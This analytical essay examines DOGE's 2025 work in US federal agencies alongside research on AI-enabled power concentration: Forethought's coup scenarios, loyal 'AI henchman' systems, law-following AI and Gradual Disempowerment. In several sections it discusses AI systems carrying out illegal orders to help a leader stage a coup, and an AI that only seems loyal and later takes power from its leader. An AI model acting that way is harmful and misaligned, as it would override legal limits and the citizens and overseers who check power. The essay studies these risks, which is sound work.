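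A leader would gain a lot even if AI replaced only the officials most likely to object. AI could also help a leader without anyone breaking the law. Davidson and colleagues note that governments often have legal powers they barely use because they lack the staff. A tax agency that has the staff to audit only a few of the president's critics could audit all of them if the labor were nearly free. Each audit might be lawful on its own, so an AI system that refused only illegal instructions might carry out every one. Forethought makes the related point that slow bureaucracy has limited how far leaders could impose their will. AI could remove that limit, though it would also speed up ordinary public services.

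An AI workforce would still depend on people at first. Engineers would have to adapt the models and keep them running, and technicians would have to maintain the data centers. Any of them could refuse to do this work or talk to the press. Davidson and colleagues expect AI companies to automate their own research too, until perhaps only a few executives direct it. Before then, a leader who replaced officials with AI would depend on fewer people, many of them employed by a private company.

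### Who the AI would obey

The fourth premise is about singular loyalty, which the report illustrates with a scenario. A popular president announces that AI systems will be deployed throughout the executive branch, and demands that they put presidential directives first and make only minimal checks on whether an instruction is legal. The press protests and some officials resign, but the president still replaces staff with loyal AI. Judges allow it under pressure from the president.

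In a second scenario, which involves no plan to seize power, a military facing a dangerous rival hurries to buy robots to replace its soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first when the two conflict. The robots would therefore obey illegal orders in some situations, including orders that helped the head of state stage a coup.

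Davidson and colleagues expect public scrutiny to push developers toward AI systems that respect the law, especially in government and the military, and they do not claim that AI will be "slavishly loyal" by default. They worry that leaders have strong reasons to want obedient systems and enough legitimate authority to demand them. An emergency could also cut the scrutiny short.

Lawful behavior is also hard to specify. In a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may each insist that the other is acting illegally, and an AI system would need some way to decide between them. It might also have less context than a human official. A leader could give it false information, or use another AI to search for a legal argument that it would accept but an experienced officer would not.

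In the interview Davidson described how a president might defend loyal military AI. Armed drones already follow instructions without checking whether they are legal, and the president is commander in chief, so robots that obey the president would look like a continuation of normal practice. Davidson thought such robots would go against the intent of the Constitution, which separates and limits control of the military. He was not confident that its text would forbid them, since its drafters had no reason to consider robot armies.

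O'Keefe and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. They call an AI system loyal if it consistently acts for its principal's benefit, as instructed. Such a system could be designed to refuse illegal instructions, or it could be what they call an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever doing so serves the principal. A henchman would still avoid offenses that could get its principal into trouble, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being searched. But it would not fear prison or have any reason to testify against its principal in return for a lighter sentence.

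The biggest difficulty for the fourth premise is the order of events. When the president in the report's scenario announces the plan, human officials still run the government and can use every form of resistance the AI would later remove. The president has to withstand the resignations and the press, and win over the judges, before the loyal AI is in place. A leader who can do all that has already escaped many of the usual limits. The military scenario is more plausible in this respect because officials have no obvious moment to resist. Each can regard the purchase as a necessary defense measure, and the flaw might go unnoticed until someone gave an illegal order.

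Making an AI system reliably loyal to a leader may also be technically difficult. *Law-Following AI* proposes designing systems to refuse illegal orders, and notes that leading AI companies already instruct their systems to follow the law. A response, *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), objects that developers cannot simply build lawfulness in, because an AI model's behavior comes from training rather than line-by-line programming and cannot be reduced to fixed rules. A leader who wanted loyalty would face the same problem. A system that sometimes broke the law despite its training might also sometimes disobey the president, who might not discover this until a coup was under way.

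### How much of the check would disappear

If the first four premises hold, a leader could act without the officials who might have refused. O'Keefe and colleagues use an imaginary prison to show how this could affect people even without a coup. A prisoner needs daily medicine to avoid permanent damage to their eyesight. To punish the prisoner for disrespect, the warden forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacist to withhold it. The prisoner can sue a human warden for violating a constitutional right, and the state would probably pay the damages.

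If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue it, because the relevant statute applies only to a "person". The medical staff would not be liable, because the system had deceived them, and in a state with strong legal immunity the prisoner could not sue the government either. Nobody would have to answer in court for the same injury. This gap comes from current law, and legislators could close it.

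Replacing officials with AI would still leave other checks on a leader, including courts, legislatures, elections and the press. 80,000 Hours adds that slow or incomplete automation would give society time to adapt, and that competition between AI companies could make capable systems widely available. A president's opponents could then use their own AI to scrutinize decisions and organize resistance.

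Yet several of the remaining checks depend on officials. A judge can order an agency to release a payment, but someone at the agency has to release it, just as staff at the Bureau of the Fiscal Service had to apply the court order limiting the foreign aid review. If AI loyal only to the president did their jobs, the court might have to rely on the US Marshals, who enforce federal court orders but belong to the Justice Department. An election result also has little effect unless the people who control the government's offices, accounts and weapons accept it. The argument is therefore strongest where loyal AI has replaced the officials who carry out the decisions of courts and voters. Replacing other officials would weaken the checks on a leader but not end them.

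### Why alignment does not solve the problem

Much AI safety research aims at alignment, which here means that an AI system reliably does what its operator wants. On this argument, achieving alignment would not remove the danger, because a president planning a coup would want officials who reliably do what the president wants. Forethought says in its later article that a perfectly aligned AI would still be catastrophic if it loyally served someone staging a coup.

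Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pressed Davidson on this point. Filan said that in the simplest kind of executive coup, the technology that makes military AI obey the president is alignment, which researchers hope to achieve. Better alignment would therefore seem to make a coup easier. Davidson replied that this depends largely on what the president believes about the AI. Those beliefs can be true or false, which gives four cases, and he discussed three of them.

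| Would the AI really stay loyal? | What the leader believes | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | It is loyal | The leader can use it to seize power and keep it |
| No, but it seems loyal | It is loyal | The coup may succeed, and the AI may later take power from the leader |
| No | It is not loyal | A sensible leader does not rely on it |
| Yes | It may not be loyal | A cautious leader holds back, although the plan could have worked |

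In the second case, the president stages the coup without having solved alignment. Davidson thinks most people who worry about misaligned AI have this case in mind, since they fear systems that only appear to be under control. Solving alignment would then change who rules after the coup, but not whether it happens. He concedes that leaders would be warier if everyone knew alignment was unsolved, so a solution that everyone knew about would increase the risk of a coup.

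That concession matters more than Davidson's answer suggests. Leaders act based on what they believe, so research that exposes hidden disloyalty in AI without fixing it should discourage them from relying on AI. Research that makes AI verifiably obedient should encourage them to rely on it, unless developers also settle whom it must obey and when it must refuse.

Some people use "alignment" more broadly, to mean that AI acts for the good of society. A system aligned in that sense might refuse to help with a coup. But the disagreement is then about whose wishes the AI should follow, and making it more reliable cannot settle that. An AI system that can refuse a president's illegal order must also be able to judge that the order is illegal, and it could wrongly refuse a lawful one.

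### States that no longer need their citizens

In January 2025, the month DOGE began its work, Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*, which reaches a related conclusion without assuming that anyone plots to seize power. It argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them. States have needed educated workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers, which has given rulers a reason to fund schools and extend political rights. If AI did most of the work, generated most of the tax revenue and staffed the security forces, that reason would weaken even if elections continued.

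The closest existing comparison is the "rentier state", which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil. Its government depends less on taxing citizens and can use the resource income to keep the army and the wealthy loyal. The comparison supports the argument only in part. Norway earns enormous sums from oil and is still one of the world's most stable democracies. Its democratic institutions were well established before it found the oil, so existing institutions can evidently survive a change in where the money comes from. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army, and the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* removes that dependence too.

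Kulveit and colleagues also explain why an ordinary government might choose AI officials over human ones. If the government can control them, AI officials do not take bribes, build rival centers of power or challenge authority out of personal conviction. A reformer trying to end corruption would welcome the first two qualities as much as an aspiring dictator would. But a government that adopted AI officials for those qualities would also get the third, which removes the refusals described above.

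The two accounts differ over who ends up in control. Davidson and colleagues fear that a leader will have too much power because the AI obeys. Kulveit and colleagues think politicians could lose power as well, as they come to rely on AI to draft laws, interpret them and advise on which ones to pass. In their account, a government could replace its officials for efficiency, without anyone intending to escape a check on power, and later find that neither voters nor ministers could steer it.

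## Writers who took DOGE as an example, and what they said it showed

The first writers to present DOGE as a warning about AI and executive power worked on computer security and technology policy. Two of their essays appeared on 9 and 10 February 2025, about two months before Forethought published its report on AI-enabled coups. The researchers who study advanced AI relied mainly on other examples.

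The two essays came out so early that their writers knew very little about DOGE's AI tools. The Washington Post had just reported that DOGE members were running Education Department data through AI software. Lavingia had not yet joined DOGE, and Fox had not yet met the leaders of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). Most of the essays' claims about AI were therefore predictions, which later evidence from VA and NEH can help check.

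### Changing the government with one instruction

Computer security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in The Atlantic that replacing civil servants with AI would let executives change the government's behavior at once (*It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, 2025). They started from the Post's report, in which an unnamed official who had been tracking DOGE said its ultimate aim was to replace "the human workforce with machines". The official's remark is weak evidence of a plan, since it is one observer's reading of DOGE's intentions.

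Schneier and Sanders argued that a new president's orders often have little effect until public servants change what they do. There are so many of them, and they stay so long, that the government changes slowly, whether one sees them as dedicated professionals or as a "deep state". Firing and replacing tens of thousands of them is a huge undertaking, but swapping one AI system for another, or editing the rules it follows, would be much simpler. They thought a single changed prompt could make a welfare program favor one group over another, change whom immigration agencies investigate first, or turn a regulator's attention away from a particular company.

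Davidson and colleagues worry mostly about orders that officials ought to refuse. Schneier and Sanders also discuss the judgment officials use every day in carrying out lawful orders. Written law never settles everything, so presidents, appointees and civil servants all have some room to interpret it. Suppose a benefits rule excuses a late application if the applicant had "good cause". Thousands of caseworkers will read those words slightly differently, and a president who wants a harsher reading has to get all of them to adopt it. If one AI system handled the applications, the harsher reading could apply to everyone the same day, with no change to the statute.

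Spreading out judgment like this has drawbacks, because two people with the same excuse can get different answers depending on who handles the file. Schneier and Sanders accept that AI could also help a newly elected leader do what voters asked for. A successor could also reverse a bad instruction as quickly as it was issued. They conclude that each transfer of power would matter much more without the slowness that frustrates one president but also limits the next.

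DOGE was in one respect an odd example for them to choose, because by their own account Trump was still redirecting the government by replacing people in 2025. They wrote that his purge might be the last time a president needed to do that. On their account, the purge showed how much work AI might save a later president.

The closest thing to their single prompt change came a few weeks later at VA, where any edit Lavingia made to toughen his prompt applied to every contract the tool then read. Getting hundreds of contracting staff to adopt a stricter standard would have taken longer and started arguments. But his edits changed only a list of suggestions, and VA officials still had to end the contracts themselves. DOGE's tools also ran on different models in different agencies, so no single instruction could have reached all of them.

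Schneier and Sanders said that the few companies that decide how the leading models work and which instructions they follow could also gain control. These companies could change a model's biases without the public noticing. They are open to pressure from politicians and have reasons to seek their favor. Musk was on both sides of this relationship, as the public face of DOGE and the founder of xAI. A president who governed through a company's model would depend on that company, so the president's power would be less complete than the phrase "at the press of a button" suggests.

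Neither author opposed the use of AI in government. They noted that the Biden administration had disclosed more than 2,000 AI applications in development, including tools to assess disaster damage and find fraudulent Medicare billing. In September, Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* (2025) said that a constructive DOGE could have had the Digital Service coordinate such projects and required each one to explain publicly how it would follow a common set of principles, as Canada does. Like DOGE, this plan would have started with an existing technology unit that had a mandate across the government, but without DOGE's secrecy.

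### An AI coup without capable AI

A day before the Atlantic article, *Anatomy of an AI Coup* (Salvaggio, 2025) described DOGE's work as a political coup already under way. Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher, was a fellow at Tech Policy Press, which published the essay. His "AI coup" transfers political decisions from elected representatives to machines, and so to whoever controls the machines, without soldiers or martial law. He called this "political offloading" because it spares a government having to win the argument in public.

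In his account, officials who want to get rid of an agency's staff start with the excuse that AI can do the work. People then argue about how the software would do it and forget to ask whether the staff should go. Existing AI is enough, because it only has to look like a plausible replacement until the staff have left, taking with them their knowledge of how the institution works. Whoever writes the chatbot's standing instructions can then turn the agency to a different purpose. If the system later breaks down, the government has to rely on the technology companies that built it, because nobody else understands it.

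Schneier and Sanders's argument depends on AI carrying out instructions fairly well, because otherwise a single command from the president would produce chaos instead of control. Salvaggio thought failure was certain and would even help the people responsible. Poor results from DOGE's tools therefore weaken Schneier and Sanders's argument but not Salvaggio's.

The humanities grants are the best evidence for Salvaggio's view, although the details came out only later, in court. He had written that AI is best at producing justifications, and ChatGPT's explanations served as justifications in Fox's spreadsheet. But Fox and Cavanaugh also targeted hundreds of grants that ChatGPT had not linked to DEI, so they were willing to act without a justification from AI. VA, by contrast, defended its cancellations by stressing how many times people had reviewed them.

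Salvaggio also said the first sign of a completed coup would be that control over spending and programs set by Congress had passed to an automated system. No court or audit has found that this happened under DOGE. Fox and Cavanaugh did take over decisions about money that Congress had provided, but they made the choices themselves. No documented DOGE tool caused the AI-driven national crisis that Salvaggio expected to follow. His claim that technology companies would welcome the harm is an inference about their motives.

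In the essay, Salvaggio was hostile to talk of existential risk, the idea that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently take control from it. He contrasted the "banal" coup he described with Musk's warnings about AI taking over by force. He thought years of such warnings had persuaded legislators that AI was a security threat that only Silicon Valley's technical elite could manage, which would leave that elite well placed to profit from a crisis. He drew on the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued that a country with atomic bombs needs a rigid chain of command to control them. If people believe AI is as dangerous as a bomb, they may accept the same kind of command over the agencies that use it.

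This objection works better against stories of AI acting on its own than against Forethought's report, in which people seize power and the AI obeys them. Salvaggio ended by telling readers to ask who controls the machines instead of whether the machines can be trusted, which is consistent with Davidson and colleagues' argument. They differ about capability. Salvaggio described language models as word predictors that cannot make meaningful inferences about the world. That description has dated quickly, but he also advised critics not to rest their case on the technical limits of particular systems.

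### Coup or consulting project

People who follow AI risk argued about the Treasury story on an online forum, but they were concerned about the access itself and hardly mentioned AI. Some said that giving administrator accounts to a group of newcomers looked like the start of a coup. One commenter disagreed, saying that coups in other countries do not usually start with data scientists and that this kind of access is quite normal in management consulting and private equity. According to the commenter, new owners who want to cut costs bring in analysts and remove the rules that keep them from the data, and sometimes this works well. The commenter did accept that a business might reasonably take the security risk of twenty new administrator accounts while the federal government should not.

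Another participant replied that coups very often start by bypassing or removing a government's professionals and putting loyal people in charge of important controls, and that the payment system is one of these, whatever job titles the newcomers have. The participant also doubted that consulting was a good model, and asked whether anyone would do the same in a commercial bank, where rules matter more.

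They also disagreed about why this story deserved so much attention. The skeptic was more worried about other things the administration was doing, such as collecting the names of intelligence officers by email. Another participant replied that many of Trump's most alarming statements were only talk, while people were actually doing something at Treasury. This participant saw the access as one of several moves to gather power in the president's office, along with dismissing inspectors general without the required notice to Congress and withholding money that Congress had appropriated. A third person objected that a president who reorganizes departments is not clearly breaking the law.

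The consulting comparison fits the form of the Treasury project, a short review approved from above, better than it fits the unusually broad access that Elez received. Neither side of the discussion developed another difference, which is who controls payments. A company's owners can normally decide which of its bills to pay, so a consultant who works for them already has the backing of the person in charge. A president does not have that freedom, because Congress decides what the money is for and the law makes agency officials responsible for certifying each payment. An analyst with the president's backing can therefore still lack permission from the people who have legal authority over the payments.

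The coup comparison makes sense only for an executive coup, by a leader already in power, because DOGE worked for a sitting, elected president and had no government to overthrow. In February 2025, nobody on the forum could tell whether a few weeks of access to payment data was an early step toward such a coup or a badly run audit.

### DOGE as an opening for AI safety

Another forum post, written while Musk was still prominent in DOGE, drew a very different lesson, that people worried about AI should try to influence DOGE's staff. Changing government policy normally means persuading many officials, and lobbyists in the United States spend billions of dollars a year on it. DOGE was small, young and good with technology, and it seemed to have the attention of Musk and perhaps the president, so a few conversations might achieve what years of ordinary lobbying could not. The post suggested that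 readers talk to DOGE's members about the dangers of AI or, at more risk to their reputations, apply to join.

The author saw DOGE as a layer between the president's inner circle and the rest of the government. Any broad instruction leaves thousands of small choices to the people who carry it out. Ordinary policies would still go through the usual agencies, but a president who wanted something that went against norms or formal limits would need a loyal and technically skilled team. If very powerful AI arrived during Trump's term, DOGE might be that team, and its members' views on safety could matter a great deal.

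This is close to the argument about AI-enabled power concentration, except that the author treated the danger as an opportunity. A small, loyal team is both easy to influence and dangerous because so few other people have a say. The plan would have made AI safety depend on the private judgment of a few unelected people. The author did recognize some of the risks, including that AI safety would come to look like a partisan cause and that DOGE's members might respond to the warnings by trying to build AI faster than other countries.

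A commenter rejected the plan because it relied on DOGE's stated purpose being its real one. The commenter argued that DOGE existed to provide a pretext for firing anyone who might get in Trump's way. An official who began investigating something illegal could be fired along with a dozen people chosen at random, and nobody would notice the suspicious dismissal. The random firings would also make this hard to prove or disprove from outside. The mass firing of probationary employees shows that large cuts were made with poor explanations, but not that anyone used them to hide the removal of a particular investigator.

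Any influence the plan brought over DOGE's leaders would also have been short-lived, because Musk and Davis left in May 2025 and the central team had faded by November. Some members stayed on in agencies, where their opinions about AI might still matter.

### What the researchers on advanced AI said

Davidson and colleagues cite no source on DOGE in their April 2025 report, even though they published it when DOGE was most active. Their cases of backsliding, in which an elected leader gradually removes checks on power, are Venezuela, Hungary and Poland. They add only that commentators had expressed concern about early signs of the trend in rich liberal democracies. The 80,000 Hours overview of extreme power concentration says its scenario is not meant to depict real actors.

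Davidson came somewhat closer to American politics in interviews. The contents list for the Future of Life Institute's July interview, *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025), includes a segment on backsliding in Venezuela and Hungary with "U.S. parallels", but the heading does not mention DOGE. An April interview with 80,000 Hours opens with the Industrial Revolution. Davidson says it helped democracy emerge because countries gained an advantage from having educated, free populations, and that AI could reverse this.

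Rose Hadshar, who wrote the Forethought report with Davidson and Finnveden, does not mention DOGE in a later interview with 80,000 Hours. Her remarks suggest several possible reasons. She wanted a very broad coalition against extreme power concentration, and thought careless writing could turn the issue into a left-wing or right-wing cause. She first drafted her article for the organization about AI-enabled coups, then changed the subject to power concentration, partly because the word "coups" seemed likely to start political fights. "Boring is good," she said. She also changed it because she had come to care more about routes to power that do not involve a coup, such as extreme wealth and control over what people know.

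Hadshar also told 80,000 Hours that if AI never got any better than it was then, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. She worries more about AI that can do most or all human work, and a tool that misjudged hospital contracts from their first few pages provides little evidence about such AI. She also expects that a seizure of power might come at the end of a long and messy process, when the world looks very different and plans to protect today's US government no longer apply. Someone with that view has less reason to study what happened at Treasury in 2025.

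The researchers' silence about DOGE therefore doesn't show what they thought of it. Avoiding current politics keeps their argument acceptable to more people, but it also leaves them less to test the argument against. Davidson and colleagues, for example, describe a president who replaces officials with loyal AI despite resignations and protests in the press. DOGE offered a chance to see how real officials, judges and agency heads respond when a president's team tries to move fast.

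In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues mention DOGE only in a footnote, and their argument does not rely on it.

### Farrell: belief in powerful AI helped to produce DOGE

The political scientist Henry Farrell asked how ideas about AI had helped bring about DOGE, rather than the usual question of what DOGE revealed about AI. *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, published in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, summarizes a paper he wrote with the statistician Cosma Shalizi. They argue that speculation about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a person can, "helped inspire" DOGE.

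Farrell and Shalizi say that people who expect AGI often picture government as a chain of command whose main problem is that the lower levels fail to do what those at the top want. Someone who accepts that picture and thinks AGI is close can easily conclude that AI would fix this by carrying out the leader's program without delays or resistance. Farrell also sees the influence of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, and of the philosopher Nick Land, whose writing imagines machine logic remaking society.

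Farrell and Shalizi write that AGI speculation does not deserve all the blame for the attack on the federal bureaucracy, which had many overlapping causes. Farrell would be "startled" to learn that Vought, the White House budget director, had been reading online manifestos about technology. This exception matters because the budget office made the broadest attempt to hold back grants. Many conservatives had wanted to shrink the civil service and bring it under presidential control long before language models existed.

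There is some direct evidence for a milder version of the claim. Salvaggio quotes a recording of Shedd, the head of technology at GSA, telling staff that many programs would have to continue as the government shrank, which he called a "huge opportunity for technology and automation". This shows that Shedd expected software to take over the work of people who had left. It does not show that he expected AGI, or that the cuts depended on it. DOGE's founding order does not mention such a belief, and the orders on staff cuts make sense without it. Establishing the stronger claim would require evidence that the people who planned the cuts went further or faster because they thought powerful AI was about to arrive.

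Farrell's distinction between DOGE and other reformers is better supported. Programmable Mutter separates them by whom they wanted officials to respond to. DOGE's supporters wanted officials to respond to the leadership. The other reformers, on the left and center-right, wanted to trust officials more, so that they could deal with obvious problems and hear from the public without waiting for instructions. In early 2025 it was easy to mistake DOGE for a rough version of the same idea, because both groups wanted government to work faster. A tool for finding and removing officials who resist serves only the aim of DOGE's supporters, whereas a tool that processes applications faster could serve either group's.

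Farrell's view also challenges Schneier and Sanders, who fear a government that changes direction as soon as its leader gives an instruction. Farrell expects AI to have much messier effects on bureaucracies. DOGE's record so far supports his view, with contract values wrong by a factor of nearly a thousand and a grant about plastics and building codes labeled as DEI. But better models could make fewer such mistakes, and Farrell's point that an obedient bureaucracy appeals to some leaders would then matter more.

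### Cause, coincidence or illustration

The writers used DOGE for quite different purposes, and their arguments need very different things from AI.

| When | Who | What they took DOGE to show | What the argument needs from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February 2025 | Salvaggio | Politicians can use AI as an excuse to remove officials and avoid debate | It looks like a plausible replacement |
| 10 February 2025 | Schneier and Sanders | Replacing officials with AI would let a leader redirect the government at once | It does routine work as instructed |
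| February 2025 | Forum commenters | Insiders' access to payments resembles a coup, or a consulting project | Nothing |
| Spring 2025 | Author of the forum post on influence | A small, loyal team is a cheap way to promote AI safety | It becomes very powerful during Trump's term |
| April 2025 | Davidson and colleagues | Nothing, since they do not use it as a case | It outperforms top human experts |
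| After DOGE's early work | Farrell, in Programmable Mutter | Belief in imminent AGI helped to inspire the cuts | Nothing, as long as people believe in it |

DOGE clearly prompted the two February essays. Both respond to news from the preceding weeks and would have been different without it.

The dates make it unlikely that DOGE caused the concern among researchers on advanced AI. In 2023, two years before DOGE existed, Finnveden co-wrote a paper which, as Davidson and colleagues summarize it, argued that AGI could preserve a set of values or institutions indefinitely. The coup report's reference list gives 29 January 2025 as the access date for its figures on the brain's computing power and American working hours, two days before the New York Times reported Lebryk's departure from Treasury. *Gradual Disempowerment* came out in the same month as Trump's inauguration, too soon for DOGE's conduct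 to have shaped an argument of that length.

DOGE may still have had a smaller influence. Davidson and colleagues finished their report in April, after ten weeks of news about DOGE, which may have partly inspired their scenario of a president overriding resignations to install loyal AI. The scenario could equally have come from Watergate, which they do discuss. Hadshar describes the clearest shift in how these researchers presented the subject, from coups to power concentration in general, but DOGE is not one of the two reasons she gives for it.

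## How far the comparison holds

Carrying out a decision without the usual officials requires six steps: authority, access, analysis, decision, execution and overcoming any refusal. The table compares how DOGE handled each step in 2025 with what AI would have to do for the argument about power concentration to apply.

| Step | Who or what did it in 2025 | What the argument about AI requires |
|---|---|---|
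| Authority | Trump's orders, agency heads' legal powers and appointments to agency posts | A leader with enough authority to install loyal AI, which cannot supply that authority itself |
| Access | Agency leaders gave the instruction, and technical staff set up the accounts | AI with standing permission to read and change government systems |
| Analysis | Language models at VA and NEH; elsewhere mostly staff, keyword searches and account codes | AI that understands a file as well as the official who normally handles it |
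| Decision | Agency leaders, managers and DOGE members and, for some NEH grants, in effect ChatGPT | AI that settles most cases without a person checking each one |
| Execution | Contracting, payment and personnel staff; Fox's emails at NEH | AI that can end a contract, stop a payment or enforce an order |
| Overcoming refusal | Dismissals, involuntary leave, reassignments and resignation offers | AI that does the work of the people who refused, and does not refuse |

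DOGE relied heavily on language models only for analysis. For most of its other work, it relied on credentials and presidential backing. CNN reported, for example, that the energy secretary gave a DOGE member access to the Energy Department's information systems against the advice of the department's lawyers and technology officials. DOGE didn't need software to get this access, because the secretary outranked them.

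Without AI, DOGE would still have entered OPM's systems, emailed two million employees and seen Treasury's payment files. Fox and Cavanaugh would probably still have cancelled most of the humanities grants. VA would have had a cruder list of contracts, or the same list some weeks later. But almost none of this could have happened without Trump's backing.

The objection that AI played only a small part is correct, so it is wrong to claim that AI let DOGE take control of agencies. The objection weakens Schneier and Sanders's argument less, because they were writing about what a later president could do. DOGE's members used AI where they were short of labor, because a few engineers cannot read 76,000 contracts. For the other steps, they had people who were willing to help or who followed instructions. A leader with fewer such people would need AI for more of the steps, and the tools of early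 2025 could not have done them.

### An elected president

DOGE acted for a president who had just won an election, and many conservatives would say this settles the matter. Unitary executive theory starts from Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to a president. Its supporters conclude that the president must be able to direct, and if necessary dismiss, everyone who exercises that power. On this view, an official who blocks a lawful order defies the voters' choice, and a team that bypasses that official restores the proper chain of command.

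The Supreme Court has since moved closer to this position. On 29 June 2026, in Trump v. Slaughter, it overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause, though it made an exception for the Federal Reserve. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) interprets the ruling as an attempt to make government easier to understand, since voters know whom to blame if one elected person answers for everything. Caputo doubts that voters can keep track of so many decisions, even if the president is responsible for all of them. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, warned that the agencies' powers still exist and "have just been reassigned to the President".

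The theory concerns who may give orders inside the executive branch, and it does not make every order lawful. A president with complete control of Treasury still has to follow the laws on how to spend the money, and OPM has to follow the Privacy Act whoever runs it. The rulings against DOGE over OPM's records and the humanities grants rested on limits of this kind. Winning an election also does not answer Davidson and colleagues' argument, because they define an "executive coup" as one carried out by a head of state already in office.

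Supporters of the theory also disagree about how far it goes. In the weaker version, a president may dismiss an official who refuses to sign something, but Congress can still require that the decision be made by whoever holds that post, so there is always someone who could refuse. In the stronger version, the president may make the decision personally, even where a statute gives it to someone else. A president who held the stronger view and had capable AI would need very few people's consent.

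The objection does defeat the claim that the whole episode was a coup. An elected president's appointees can often lawfully order a review of payments, offer employees money to resign and end contracts that allow early termination. In those cases, a slow or unwilling official was an obstacle to a policy, and removing that obstacle was not in itself an abuse.

A president who can fire officials for refusing orders also has less need for AI that would carry out those orders. A new rule, which Trump put into effect by executive order in June 2026, gives the president more power to fire career officials in posts that influence policy. But firing an official helps only if a competent person will take the job.

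Haddad (2026), in *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year*, analyzed OPM's monthly workforce data and found that government attorneys were quitting at nearly twice their highest rate before 2025. Three in ten of the new officers at Immigration and Customs Enforcement had already left. The data do not show why these people left, and some may have found better jobs. Still, a president who can dismiss anyone can run out of people to appoint, and capable AI would add most to a president's power in that situation.

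### Courts, resignations and leaks

DOGE also met the kind of resistance that loyal AI is supposed to remove. A judge restricted access to Treasury's systems less than three weeks after the inauguration. Agency heads told their staff not to answer the "five things" email. About a third of the roughly 65 people still at the old Digital Service resigned in protest that February. Unnamed officials kept reporters informed throughout.

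These checks worked unevenly. Cote ruled on OPM's records 21 months after DOGE got access to them, and by then the DOGE members at OPM had left the agency. McMahon ruled on the humanities grants 13 months after their cancellation, when the researchers had already lost a year of work. The Supreme Court meanwhile let the DOGE team at SSA keep working with identifiable records.

Resignations did even less to slow DOGE. Lebryk's departure allowed Krause to take over his duties, and the Digital Service staff who quit could no longer see or object to what was going on. An official who refuses an order and stays is more of an obstacle than one who leaves, although a resignation can alert the public, as it did in Lebryk's case.

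Leaks may have been the fastest check on DOGE's access. OPM withdrew the engineers' access to two personnel systems on the day The Washington Post reported that they had it, although the timing does not prove that the article was the reason.

This resistance is evidence against the idea that DOGE had escaped outside control in 2025, and it supports the premise that officials can limit a leader. Nearly every check on DOGE began with a person who worked in an agency, saw something wrong and told a reporter, a judge or a senator. If AI had done those people's jobs, some of the lawsuits would have had no witnesses. Outsiders could still have sued over cancelled grants, as the scholars did, because they were notified by letter.

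### Savings and the end of the team

DOGE missed its own target. Musk spoke during the 2024 campaign of cutting at least $2 trillion, and later of $1 trillion. DOGE claims $215 billion in savings on its website, according to *DOGE Got Audited, and the Receipts Were a Mess* (Burgat, 2026). About $110 billion of that comes from ending contracts, grants and leases. The rest is supposed to come from staff cuts, changes to regulations and lower interest costs.

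Auditors could not confirm even the $110 billion. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), an August audit named after the web page where DOGE lists its savings, found that DOGE had not used its stated method to calculate most of the contract savings. DOGE had also published too little information for anyone to check how it calculated 96 percent of its claimed grant savings. Of the 264 leases on the page, 108 were already being terminated when DOGE was created. The page also claimed $1.7 billion in savings from a Defense Department contract for computer services at military hospitals and clinics, but the department had neither ended nor reduced the contract. GAO found potential savings in some of the contracts it examined but gave no verified total to replace DOGE's.

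The $2 trillion target was never realistic. The government paid out roughly $7 trillion in fiscal year 2025, judging by the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's share of payments. DOGE's savings figures of $110 billion and $215 billion would be about 1.6 percent and 3 percent of that, if all the savings fell in a single year. The government committed just over $2 trillion to contracts, grants and leases that year. To save $2 trillion from these, DOGE would have had to cancel almost all of them, including the grants that pay for much of the states' health care for the poor.

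DOGE missed its savings goal by a wide margin and its central leadership had gone within the year, so critics can fairly call it a poor model of unchecked power. But savings are a weak test of control, because a few people can end a program they dislike without saving much money. Most programs are small next to Social Security or defense. Ending the 1,400 or so humanities grants barely affected the federal budget, yet the decision passed almost entirely to Fox and Cavanaugh.

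DOGE's decline reveals a weakness in this way of governing, because power that depends on a leader's backing can disappear quickly. DOGE's members could get access because agency leaders believed they spoke for the president. That belief was hard to sustain after Musk left, and by June 2025 officials at the Department of Health and Human Services were reportedly telling staff to stop sending grant notices through DOGE. The cuts, however, have lasted much longer than the team.

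### Cutting staff and replacing them

According to Haddad, about 317,000 permanent federal employees left in 2025, more than twice the usual number. More than 130,000 accepted an offer to resign with pay, while only about 9,600 were formally laid off. The layoff figure excludes dismissed probationary employees, whom OPM records separately. The government also hired half as many people as usual.

| Permanent federal employees | Usual or earlier figure | Later figure |
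|---|---|---|
| Total in January | About 2.17 million in 2025 | About 1.93 million in 2026 |
| Hired in a full year | 167,000 | 81,000 in 2025 |
| Hired from January to August | 112,000 | About 76,000 in 2026, before late records |
| VA claims examiners hired from January to August | About 1,000 | 6 in 2026 |
| Food inspectors hired from January to August | About 290 | 1 in 2026 |

That is a fall of 11 percent in one year, and the permanent workforce shrank by about another 20,000 by August 2026. Just The News' *Federal workforce down 340,000 under Trump, nearing Clinton-era record, jobs data show* gives a larger loss, likely in part because Haddad counts only permanent staff.

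None of this shows that AI took over anyone's job. Some cuts left work undone, and agencies noticed quickly. In February 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, reportedly dismissed about 350 people and took back all but 28 the next day. The Energy Department, however, put the number dismissed at fewer than 50.

Later rehiring was modest. Newhouse (2026), in *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*, reports an analysis showing that agencies had replaced about 20,600 of the people who took the resignation offers. OPM disputed the analysis and pointed out that, by the same analysis, about 85 percent of those who left had not been replaced.

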